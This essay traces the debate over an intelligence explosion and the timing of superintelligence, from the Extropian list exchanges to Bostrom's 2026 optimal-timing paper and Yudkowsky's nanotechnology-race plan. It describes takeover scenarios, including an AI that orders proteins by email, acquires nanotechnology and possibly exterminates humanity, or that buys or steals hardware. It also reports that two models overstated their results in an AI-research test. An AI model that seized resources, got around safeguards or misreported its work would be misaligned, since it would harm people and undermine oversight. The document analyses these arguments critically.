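Hanson's own comment addressed the exponent directly. He argued that improvement gets harder because the easiest improvements come first, whereas people who expected an explosion seemed to picture an engineer who repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter and to assume that the task stays equally hard each time. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers far more capable for decades, yet the pace of chip improvement had stayed the same because chips had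 become harder to design. The chip example corresponds to a k of about 1 in the model above.

Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that the feedback loop was already running. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and probably could not have designed current chips without their predecessors. He could see why more help from computers would continue the exponential growth, but not why it would turn that growth into an explosion.

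These examples are good evidence about what happens when tools help a human mind whose basic design stays the same, but weaker evidence about minds that can change their own design, which was the new element in Good's proposal. The critics could at least extrapolate from a record, while the advocates could not cite any example of a mind that had redesigned itself.

The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, had no doubt that AI would reach the human level but questioned whether it would then rapidly improve itself. He argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves much smarter. A mind that was much faster than a human's but no smarter would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world, it would also need money and the cooperation of people and companies that worked at their usual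 speed. More expected a surge in progress, perhaps over decades, rather than a sudden break.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that a simple resistive term can make any singularity non-singular. In the model, this depends on how fast the term grows. At k = 2, friction proportional to I does not prevent the explosion once I is above a certain level. Friction that grows faster than the feedback, such as friction proportional to I³, stops the growth. The slow experiments and institutions that More described would therefore prevent an explosion only if they remained a constraint as the machines improved. Advocates expected the machines to find ways around them.

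Hanson also pointed out that economic growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much change in the growth rate. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers still did only a tiny share of the world's thinking, and that their speed would begin to matter when they did most of it. If Finney was right, the evidence then available did not count against the theory, but later evidence could test his prediction.

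Vinge defended a weaker claim than his critics had expected. He thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, but the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson complained that Vinge's concept now meant only that superhuman minds would bring big changes.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early designs of digital money, made a different objection in a 2011 blog post. He agreed that computers help to improve computers, but denied that general intelligence was growing. Machines had taken over arithmetic, then accounting, then typesetting, and each skill had had its own period of rapid growth. He expected machines built for a single job to outcompete general ones, as specialists do in a modern economy.

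Szabo had also worked with programs that evolve solutions by trial and error. They learn well only when a computer can simulate what they are learning about, which is possible for electronic circuits but not for most of the world. Improving a learning program this way is especially hard, because the only way to tell how well a new version will learn is to run it. Szabo added that every growth curve in a finite universe must eventually flatten.

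The last point is true, but it does not show that growth will level off anywhere near the human level. Chalmers's reformulation partly answers the argument from specialisation, because if programming is a capacity that amplifies itself, an explosion could begin with a machine that specialises in programming. Szabo's remarks about simulation are harder to answer. They imply that machines will improve quickly where a computer can easily score each attempt, and much more slowly elsewhere.

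### The AAAI panel

Few established AI researchers took part in these exchanges. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The AAAI asked the panel to consider, among other things, the prospect of machines surpassing human intelligence. It met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

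The interim report of the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But the report gives no argument against an explosion. The closest it comes is a remark that AI scientists found the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence, so that people could study how likely each kind was.

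In the slide presentation *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman, one of the panel's two chairs, reported that five years after the panel a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. By September 2026, belief in a rapid takeoff was widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs, according to the introduction to a sceptic's essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Better perception is a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but it is not evidence that the next improvement will be as easy as the last, so this change of opinion supports Chalmers's first premise more than his third.

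### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to supply the missing analysis. He argued that the main question is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself, by finding better algorithms or obtaining more and faster hardware.

His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron is called the multiplication factor. The reaction grows exponentially if this factor is above one and dies away if it is below one. (This factor is not the exponent in the model above.) In Chicago the factor was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the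 immediate neutrons alone had reached the same factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each cycle takes can therefore matter as much as the return.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI.

In a *fizzle*, returns diminish so sharply that reinvestment achieves almost nothing. If w units of work improve performance by only log(w), then 1,000 units give a gain of 6.908. Adding that gain to the work raises the next gain only to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change the figure.

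In a *combustion*, AI becomes part of a world economy that already grows exponentially as people reinvest what they learn, and gradually speeds up that growth. No single AI contributes more than a small fraction of the progress.

In an *explosion*, one system makes large gains quickly by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. By the time these gains run out, it is clever enough to invent better manufacturing.

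Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, though he said that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. The two had debated the question in a long series of blog posts in 2008, which they later published as a book. Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that the world economy has a slow mode, in which people's reluctance to wait for their returns limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. Based on historical trends, he expected the switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half, and he thought that a new technology could bring it sooner only by greatly raising the return on investment. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson predicted that an economy with AI would double every one to twelve months.

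That would also be a break in history, so Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about where the growth would happen. If one project can pull far ahead of everyone else, a few programmers might decide how the singularity goes. If progress spreads through the whole economy, a small nonprofit will contribute little of it, and its careful design will matter only if other builders adopt it. The Singularity Institute's plan to build a seed AI itself therefore depended on Yudkowsky being right about this as well as about the explosion.

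Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about as long as the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, and he inferred that brains had not become exponentially harder to improve. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The timing also reflects how hard the steps were for natural selection, and engineers may find different steps hard. He had a stronger answer to examples such as Hanson's, which was that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so human history may greatly understate what an AI could achieve by reinvesting its gains in itself.

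Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns on self-improvement as an open problem. He asked each side to write down the curve it expected those returns to follow, so that some curves could be ruled out by checking them against history. This was a considerably weaker claim than Good's, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

### AI research by AI in 2026

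By 2026 AI companies were using their models to develop new ones, which provided something closer to direct evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how one model carried out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol to find bugs, improve training systems and run experiments. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. It also said that no system could yet design its own successor without human help.

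Szabo's objection is now considerably weaker, because one general-purpose model does many jobs that he expected separate machines to do, and does them in a competitive market. Max More's doubt that human-level AI would have anything special to contribute also looks weaker, since a company can run many copies of a model at once. The AAAI panel's disappointment with the pace of the field no longer applies.

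Szabo's point about easy scoring has held up better. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent about two days on a program for training a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the training time by about 11%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had not found them by hand. Every attempt produced a number that showed whether it had worked, a condition Szabo thought favourable. A public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records, a 32-fold gain. People achieved most of that gain, though participants credited AI systems with helping on four recent records. Comparing the yield of the next 700 attempts with that of the first 700 would help show whether the easy improvements are running out.

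Inventing a new method is harder than tuning an existing one. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of this, summarised in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch chose a recent paper's training technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper to find an equally good innovation. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique. The test covers a single innovation, so the percentages are only a rough guide. In Radar Digital's November report, *FrontierML* (2026), five models also fell short of the target on 25 research challenges that gave them twelve hours to design their own experiments.

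If AI does most of the routine work and people supply the new ideas, self-improvement can run faster than before, but human researchers still limit its speed. The doubling argument does not apply until machines supply the ideas too.

None of these results measures how fast a whole laboratory progresses, and even a steady rate of progress would be hard to interpret. If each advance is harder than the last, AI could be doing much of the work and only keeping the overall rate from falling. Hanson described the same pattern among chip designers in 1998, and his is the strongest of the objections given the 2026 evidence.

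Finney's prediction was about a time when machines do most of the thinking, and it is not clear that they do so in research yet. Even when they do, whether Chalmers's third premise holds will depend on how much harder each improvement is than the last, and on how long the machines have to wait for chips and experiments.

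## What superintelligence was expected to achieve, and the cost of waiting for it

An intelligence explosion could leave everyone worse off. I. J. Good estimated the value of a superintelligent machine by comparing it with Keynes, then admitted that the value might be negative. The Singularity Institute tried to describe the benefits more directly in its 2002 page "Why Work Toward the Singularity", which replaced an introduction that Yudkowsky considered outdated.

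### The lower-bound argument

The Institute compared asking which problems a superintelligence would solve to asking Benjamin Franklin to predict computers from his experiments with electricity. It thought nobody could set an upper bound on what such a mind could do, because any proposed limit might have a simple workaround that people were not clever enough to see. But it thought people could set lower bounds.

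1. More human-style thinking, or faster human-style thinking, would be enough to solve some problem.
2. A superintelligence could do at least that much thinking.
3. So a superintelligence could probably solve the problem, perhaps by a different method or as a special case of something larger.

The 2002 argument is modest by the standards of the movement, because it relies only on abilities that people already understand. Yudkowsky had gone further in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", writing that problems are hard only for a given level of intelligence, and that a substantial increase would make all of them "obvious". That can't be literally true. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can solve certain mathematical problems, and even a brilliant mind lacks information that nobody has collected.

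The argument still needs its first premise, that problems stay unsolved for lack of thinking. In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), Anna Salamon of the Institute and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made this claim about disease, among other things, and called intelligence the bottleneck. In medicine this is partly right, though researchers also have to wait for cells to grow and trials to finish, the sort of delay Max More had in mind. The claim is less convincing for hunger, because people already know how to grow enough food, and the hungry mostly lack money or live in war zones. The Institute imagined using nanotechnology to make a million tons of bananas on a whim. Plenty on that scale would make sharing very cheap, but whoever controlled the machinery would still have to decide to share.

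The conclusion also covers only what a superintelligence could do, not what it would do. Yudkowsky later illustrated this with a fast-thinking AI that works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory that makes and ships the protein, and has molecular nanotechnology a few days later. He asked whether it would then feed the hungry, heal the sick or wipe out the human species. It could do any of these, so we can't infer from its abilities which it would choose. The claim that nobody can set an upper bound on those abilities adds to the problem, because it applies to harm as well, and the machine may find a way around any safeguard just as it may around any other supposed limit.

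The lower-bound argument is a reason to think that V, the size of the machine's effect in Good's gamble, is large, but it has no bearing on q, the chance that the effect is good.

The gap is narrower if the smarter minds are improved people, a route the Institute included in its definition of a singularity. The Institute hoped that people who became smarter would be better able to answer "So what?" about their own wealth. Someone with an enhanced brain at least starts with human concerns, while a program starts with whatever aims its designers gave it, intentionally or accidentally. Yudkowsky came to believe that a mind able to modify itself precisely would tend to keep its original motives, so the goals of the first such mind might determine the whole future. He also declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

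### Machines as heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit its culture instead of its genes. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time. After that, the machines would leave to seek their own fortunes, like grown children, while their aged parents faded away. Moravec did not see this as a failure. He thought very little would be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about the people who made them. Anyone who wanted to go with them might do so by having a robot surgeon copy their brain into a computer, layer by layer.

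On this view, the machines' own lives and achievements are part of what makes the project worthwhile. Its supporters therefore don't need to show that the machines will want to cure human diseases, but the view raises the question of whether machines' lives matter. Good had assigned zero utility to a world of unconscious machines, however complex their society. Even conscious machines might spend their lives on things their human creators could not be proud of.

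Moravec's view also gives living people very little protection. Parents may be content for their children to outlive them, but few would accept that this entitles the children to hasten their deaths to inherit sooner. The Institute promised benefits to people, so it could not treat their replacement as a success.

### Counting deaths

In November 1996, Yudkowsky announced his essay in *Sites* (1996) and gave its interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" A later FAQ for Singularitarians expressed the same wish for speed. The essay's moral case for haste was that about 150,000 people were dying worldwide every day and none of those deaths was necessary. If superintelligence would end death, each day's delay meant about 150,000 more deaths.

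The same count limits how much extra extinction risk is worth accepting to reach superintelligence sooner. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die each year, or 0.9% of the roughly 6.1 billion people alive in 2000. Bringing superintelligence forward by a year would therefore save about as many people as an extra 0.9 percentage points of extinction risk would kill on average.

This assumes that the event is otherwise safe. Let N be the number of people alive, D the number who die in a year, p the chance that the event kills everyone even without the hurry, and r the risk that the hurry adds. The people saved by an earlier event benefit only if it goes well, so the two sides balance when

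r = (D / N) × (1 − p).

If p is one half, reaching superintelligence a year sooner justifies only 0.45 percentage points of extra risk. The break-even risk for reaching it a single day sooner is about one in 40,000 if p is zero.

The calculation mainly assumes that the event would end death for everyone. If it prevented only half of all deaths, bringing it forward a year would save half as many people, and the break-even risk would halve. The calculation also counts every death as an equal loss, which is reasonable if all the survivors can expect to live for centuries. If the event merely let people live out a normal lifespan, extinction would take far more years from the average person than an ordinary death does, because most people who die in a given year are old. This would lower the break-even risk further.

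So the death count supports haste only for someone confident that a year of extra care would reduce the danger by less than about one percentage point. Yudkowsky's argument included no estimate of that reduction. *The Plan to Singularity* defined failure as sterilising the Earth and counted an outcome with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure, but it gave a number only for the deaths that waiting would cause.

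### Astronomical waste

The cost of delay becomes enormously larger if it includes people who would never be born. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how many lives an advanced civilisation could support if it spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed:

- 10^13 stars in the supercluster
- 10^42 computer operations a second from the energy and matter around each star
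- 10^17 operations a second to run one human mind.

Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10^38 minds at any one time. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives. Bostrom gives this as about 10^29 lives a second, though the division gives about 3 × 10^28.

For readers who doubt that a computer could run a mind, Bostrom made a second estimate with 10 billion biological people around each star. This gives a loss of more than 10 trillion (10^13) lives for every second of delay. He also quoted a much higher estimate by Milan Ćirković, of at least 10^46 lives a century, based on how fast the stars are using up the supply of useful energy. Bostrom thought this was too high for a lower bound, because no known technology could use all of that energy.

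Bostrom set out what looks like the strongest possible argument for speed, but he did so to reject it. The argument is that, on these figures, a donor who brought space colonisation forward by one second would do more good than by giving to almost any other charity.

Bostrom's reason was that people might never colonise space. He was concerned with existential risks, which he defined as those that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. If the usable future is a billion years long, delaying colonisation by one year loses a billionth of it. Reducing the chance of losing everything by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it in expectation, as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years" because galaxies should last for billions of years.

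Whether each second of delay loses 10^13 lives or 10^29, extinction loses a billion years' worth at the same rate. The choice between speed and safety therefore depends only on how long the future could last, though the enormous number of lives does make the future important compared with other causes. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the largest total of well-being, should follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

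Under Bostrom's definition, Earth-originating intelligence would survive with its potential intact even if Moravec's machine heirs replaced people, provided the machines went on to live worthwhile lives among the stars. Most of the lives in Bostrom's larger estimate would already be those of computer minds. Someone who counts only the people now alive would regard the replacement of people by machines as a complete loss.

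Later writers often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss that extinction would cause. Bostrom, however, used it for the loss caused by delay, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### The premises behind ten million years

Bostrom's comparison assumes that possible people count morally, so that failing to create a happy life is a loss, and that their lives would be worth living. It also assumes that well-being adds up, so that one person's happiness doesn't count for less because a trillion others are happy too, and that a life a billion years from now counts as much as a life today.

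Bostrom argued that some of these premises could be weaker. If part of what matters is variety, which might grow more slowly than population, the conclusion survives as long as another important part does add up. He said it also survives "some degree" of discounting, or giving less weight to later benefits. That is true of the claim that delay wastes a great deal, but the preference for safety over speed tolerates much less discounting. At a constant rate of 1% a year, delaying the whole future by one year loses about 1% of its value, as much as one percentage point of extinction risk. Reducing that risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about one year, rather than ten million.

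| Whose lives count | Extra extinction risk that balances a year's gain in speed |
|---|---|
| People alive in 2000, if the event ends death | 0.9 percentage points |
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | 0.0000001 percentage points |
| The same, discounted by 1% a year | About 1 percentage point |

The case for waiting also depends on waiting being safe. Suppose that war, disease and other technologies together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Ten years of waiting would then add about one percentage point of risk, so a delay would have to be far shorter than ten million years to be worthwhile. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compared this yearly risk with the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. In the model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch no longer exceeds the yearly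 background risk. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a launch risk of a few percent. Someone who fully accepts Bostrom's ethics can therefore still favor speed, if the other dangers are large and a superintelligence would remove them.

### Counting only people who exist

On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for a particular person. A possible person who is never born loses nothing. Large decisions also change who meets whom and which children are born, so on this view the interests of future people give almost no reason to choose one course over another.

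In 2003, Bostrom reasoned that if nobody now alive will live to see space colonised, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He called this a disaster on roughly the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, and thought that someone with this view would find it hard to decide where to direct their efforts.

The answer changes if some living people might survive long enough to share in the colonisation. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%, given how badly people had forecast technology. A 1% chance of a billion good years has an expected value of ten million good years. People with a person-affecting view therefore have a strong reason to prevent extinction and an equally strong reason to hurry, since people now alive gain nothing if they die of old age before humanity colonises space.

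This depends on whether a person can keep benefiting from more life and more resources. Bostrom noted that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, but suggested that future technology might turn resources into well-being more effectively. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, had already asked whether eternal life would be boring, and whether each equal increase in fun might need exponentially more computing. If it did, and each tenfold increase in computing added one unit of well-being, a person who went from an ordinary brain to computing with the entire output of a star would gain 25 units, a great but not astronomical improvement. In that case, a large enough benefit for living people would have to come mostly from longer lives.

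### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examined the person-affecting view at length. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will be fatal without treatment, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. He disagreed with people who compare building it to playing Russian roulette.

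He started with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Without it, he assumed, people have on average 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. The yearly risk of death at that age is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

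(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. The threshold is so high because the prize is 35 times what people already have. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

Launching now or never is an unusual choice, since people could also launch later. Bostrom therefore supposed that safety research reduces the danger by a fixed percentage each year. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which the risk falls. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, and m₁ the chance after a successful one. The delay that gives living people the most expected years is

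t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay if this comes out negative. Some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are as follows.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
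| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Waiting helps little if research makes no progress, and the wait can be short if progress is very fast. The wait is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly.

These delays are too short because Bostrom's figure for ordinary deaths is too high. He converted 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% (1-in-40) chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day make about 62 million a year, which is only 0.75% of a population of some 8.3 billion. The rate is this low because most people alive are young, and their risk of death comes mainly in old age. If his formula uses 0.75% and a 10% yearly fall in risk, the best delay rises from eight months to about eleven years when the initial risk is 20%, and from nine years to about twenty when it is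 50%. The right answers lie between the two sets of figures, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The 97% threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on the total number of years people have left.

Bostrom tested other assumptions himself. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the long lives that superintelligence might bring count for much less, which favors waiting. With a 50% risk falling by 1% a year, this discount changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the best choice is an immediate launch again. He also allowed for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, and this lengthened the delays somewhat.

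The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argued that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. A cure for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would favour a later one. He wrote that if people could expect the rate of ageing to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for safer AI. He did not estimate how likely such a cure is, although it could change his answer more than most of the quantities he varied.

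In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected to the general direction of Bostrom's paper, which he read as an argument for accelerating AI. He found that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He was 58 and thought that an AI catastrophe might kill him before he was 65, so he was weighing the same two dangers as Bostrom.

The choice of whom to count matters more than any of the numbers. Bostrom left future generations out of this paper, although his conclusion in 2003 had depended on them. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct. Governments seldom give any weight to people who might live in distant millennia, as a defender of the paper could point out, but that does not justify gambling with everyone who might come later.

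### The price of a short pause

Bostrom summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expected safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore favoured reaching that point quickly and pausing there, typically for months or a few years, before putting the system to general use. He also listed ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban, and said that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was less guarded in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), where he summed up the paper as "we should go for it", while noting that a pause might make sense at the very end.

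Bostrom found one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which a leading company gives up part of its lead. This pause needs no regulator to enforce it, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thought strong competition left little room for it, since any company's lead was only a few months.

Suppose one company delayed training its next model by six weeks to work on safety while its competitors carried on, so that a superintelligence able to end death arrived only two to three days later. At Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the delay would result in 340,000 to 510,000 more deaths. For someone who counts only living people, it would be justified if the safety work reduced the risk of extinction by more than about one chance in 20,000. Someone who also counts the next billion years of possible lives would need a reduction of only about one in 150 billion.

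## The argument that superintelligence had to come before nanotechnology

Bostrom's argument for putting safety ahead of speed works only if waiting is reasonably safe. Yudkowsky had already argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that it was not. He expected molecular nanotechnology, the construction of objects atom by atom, to destroy humanity unless a superintelligence arrived first. Good had not named a specific danger in his earlier claim about human survival.

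### Grey goo and nanotechnological war

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined *assemblers*, tiny machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, by putting individual molecules in place. Self-copying would make them cheap but hard to contain. If a machine and all its copies each made a new copy every thousand seconds, there would be about 68 billion of them after ten hours, unless they ran out of energy or materials. Drexler warned that artificial bacteria tougher than real ones could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People interested in nanotechnology called this kind of disaster "grey goo".

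Yudkowsky worried more about weapons designed on purpose. In a mailing-list message, *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (1999), he guessed how soon various inventions would follow the first assembler.

| Time after the first assembler | Invention |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Self-replicating weapons |
| 6 months | Spaceships |
| 1 year | Shields against accidental grey goo |
| 2 years | A working lunar colony |
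| 4 years | Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) |

Yudkowsky thought there would never be a shield against the weapons. On this schedule, the weapons would arrive three months before anyone could use nanotechnology to leave Earth. He did not derive the dates, and he admitted in the plan that he found the descent into war hard to picture. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, or of how long the software for each stage would take to write.

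Yudkowsky had better reasons for expecting a war. In January 1999 he listed several ways in which nanotechnological weapons would be less stable than nuclear ones. They would be more destructive, give less visible warning during development, favour whoever struck first, and offer more to gain from their use. He relied on Mark Gubrud's paper "Nanotechnology and International Security", in the Foresight Institute's archives. Gubrud expected a rapid series of technical revolutions to fill arsenals with secret, untested weapons and leave governments less time to decide. Older weapons, including nuclear ones, would become vulnerable to attack. Yudkowsky concluded that a threatened nuclear power might strike before it lost its deterrent.

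### The race and its deadlines

The plan's argument for building AI quickly goes as follows.

1. At the current rate of progress, someone will develop nanotechnology by about 2010.
2. Governments and others will turn it into weapons against which there is no defence.
3. The resulting war will kill most people, and may well kill everyone.
4. People cannot prevent this indefinitely, but a mind much more intelligent than theirs could.
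5. AI is the quickest way to create such a mind.
6. Therefore people should build a self-improving AI before anyone develops nanotechnology.

Step 4 requires a machine that can stop armies from using the weapons, not just give good advice, because Yudkowsky's stated goal was "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe". The machine would also have to become that powerful within the short time available, which is why the plan needed an intelligence explosion.

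In Appendix A of the plan, Yudkowsky gives each technology an arrival date on a scale he calls "Current Rate No Singularity". Each date assumes that progress continues at its current pace and that none of the other technologies arrives first and speeds it up.

| Technology | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 |
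| AI | 2020 |
| Enhancement by direct links between brains and computers | 2020 |
| People with brains enhanced since childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

Yudkowsky based his date for nanotechnology on a 1995 magazine article that quoted Drexler as predicting it for 2015. He combined this with other experts' guesses and more recent news to get a median of 2012, with a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the median to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He did not explain where the other dates came from.

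AI was ten years behind nanotechnology on this scale, and the plan was meant to close the gap. Its target was 2010, but if the median date for nanotechnology was also 2010, an AI finished that year had only about an even chance of being first, which explains why Yudkowsky preferred 2005. In another message from 1999, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. He put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30%.

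Yudkowsky thought extra money and effort could speed up AI more easily than the alternatives. In 1998 he had rejected enhancing human brains as too slow, since a really effective treatment would have to begin in infancy and would take at least a decade to show results. He also expected the first enhanced people to build an AI anyway, because he thought designing a new mind was easier than untangling an evolved one. Uploading would require a huge laboratory, which its opponents could find, whereas programmers might run an AI secretly on a network of home computers.

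Some of Yudkowsky's correspondents preferred uploading because they trusted a mind that had once been human. He answered that sabotaging AI projects would make both kinds of singularity less likely and war more likely. He wrote that humanity was in no position to be "picky" about which kind it got. This willingness to accept almost any superintelligence follows from the first three steps, but it is dangerous if some kinds of superintelligence would kill everyone.

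By January 2001 Yudkowsky had included that danger in a formula:

chance of survival = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it friendly).

Under the formula, humanity has no chance if nanotechnology comes first. A hurried project is more likely to build superintelligence before nanotechnology arrives, but it may be less likely to make its AI friendly. Hurrying helps only if it raises the chance of finishing first by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of friendliness. Yudkowsky believed that he knew how to build a Friendly AI and that AI was much less risky than nanotechnology, so he had little reason to slow down.

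### If nanotechnology came first

The plan also contained proposals for losing the race, which suggests that Yudkowsky did not consider the position completely hopeless in 2000.

His first priority was to keep some people alive, probably on survival stations in space. The stations had to support life indefinitely, let a small population grow, and stay out of the line of fire. They also had to be ready before the weapons were. Since he expected spaceships three months after the weapons, he wanted engineers to design the stations in advance.

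Yudkowsky considered the most effective proposal to be designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and running it as soon as nanotechnology provided fast enough computers. Their speed would make up for the program's lack of intelligence by letting it search far more possibilities. He compared this to the chess computer Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion moves a second to beat Garry Kasparov, who examined two moves a second. The real figure for Deep Blue was about 200 million. In March 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) told someone working to prevent a nanotechnological war that the task was hopeless in the long run. He asked for a delay of at least a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, and for help getting the computers to four people, including Moravec and himself. He needed at least 10^17 operations a second, and probably 10^21 for brute force to work.

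In case nobody could write the program, Yudkowsky proposed attaching tiny devices to the neurons of a human brain to create someone who could. He acknowledged that machines able to work safely inside a body are much harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. He also hoped that people might learn to notice their own rationalisations by watching scans of their brains, and that a desperate government might hand power to a group trained in this way, though he called that a "fringe probability".

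His last proposal was to store research on AI where it would survive a nuclear war set off by the prospect of nanotechnology. He thought such a war would set humanity back ten to fifty years, perhaps with survivors in Australia, who would then face the same race again. The stored research was meant to improve AI's chances the second time.

### Bostrom's argument about the order

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) also wanted superintelligence early, but he did not assume that nanotechnology would otherwise kill everyone. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He tentatively ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely way for intelligent life to die out suddenly, ahead of nuclear war and a badly programmed superintelligence. Accidental grey goo ranked lower. Engineers could prevent it by making replicators depend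 on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or by designing them to stop working if they mutated.

Bostrom accepted that superintelligence was dangerous. A machine told to solve a mathematical problem might turn the solar system into a computer and kill the person who asked. But he argued that people would have to face this danger eventually. If they built superintelligence first and survived, it could advise them on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the period when nanotechnology weapons existed without defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that it would make uploading much easier, which would matter if uploading was a safer route to superintelligence than AI.

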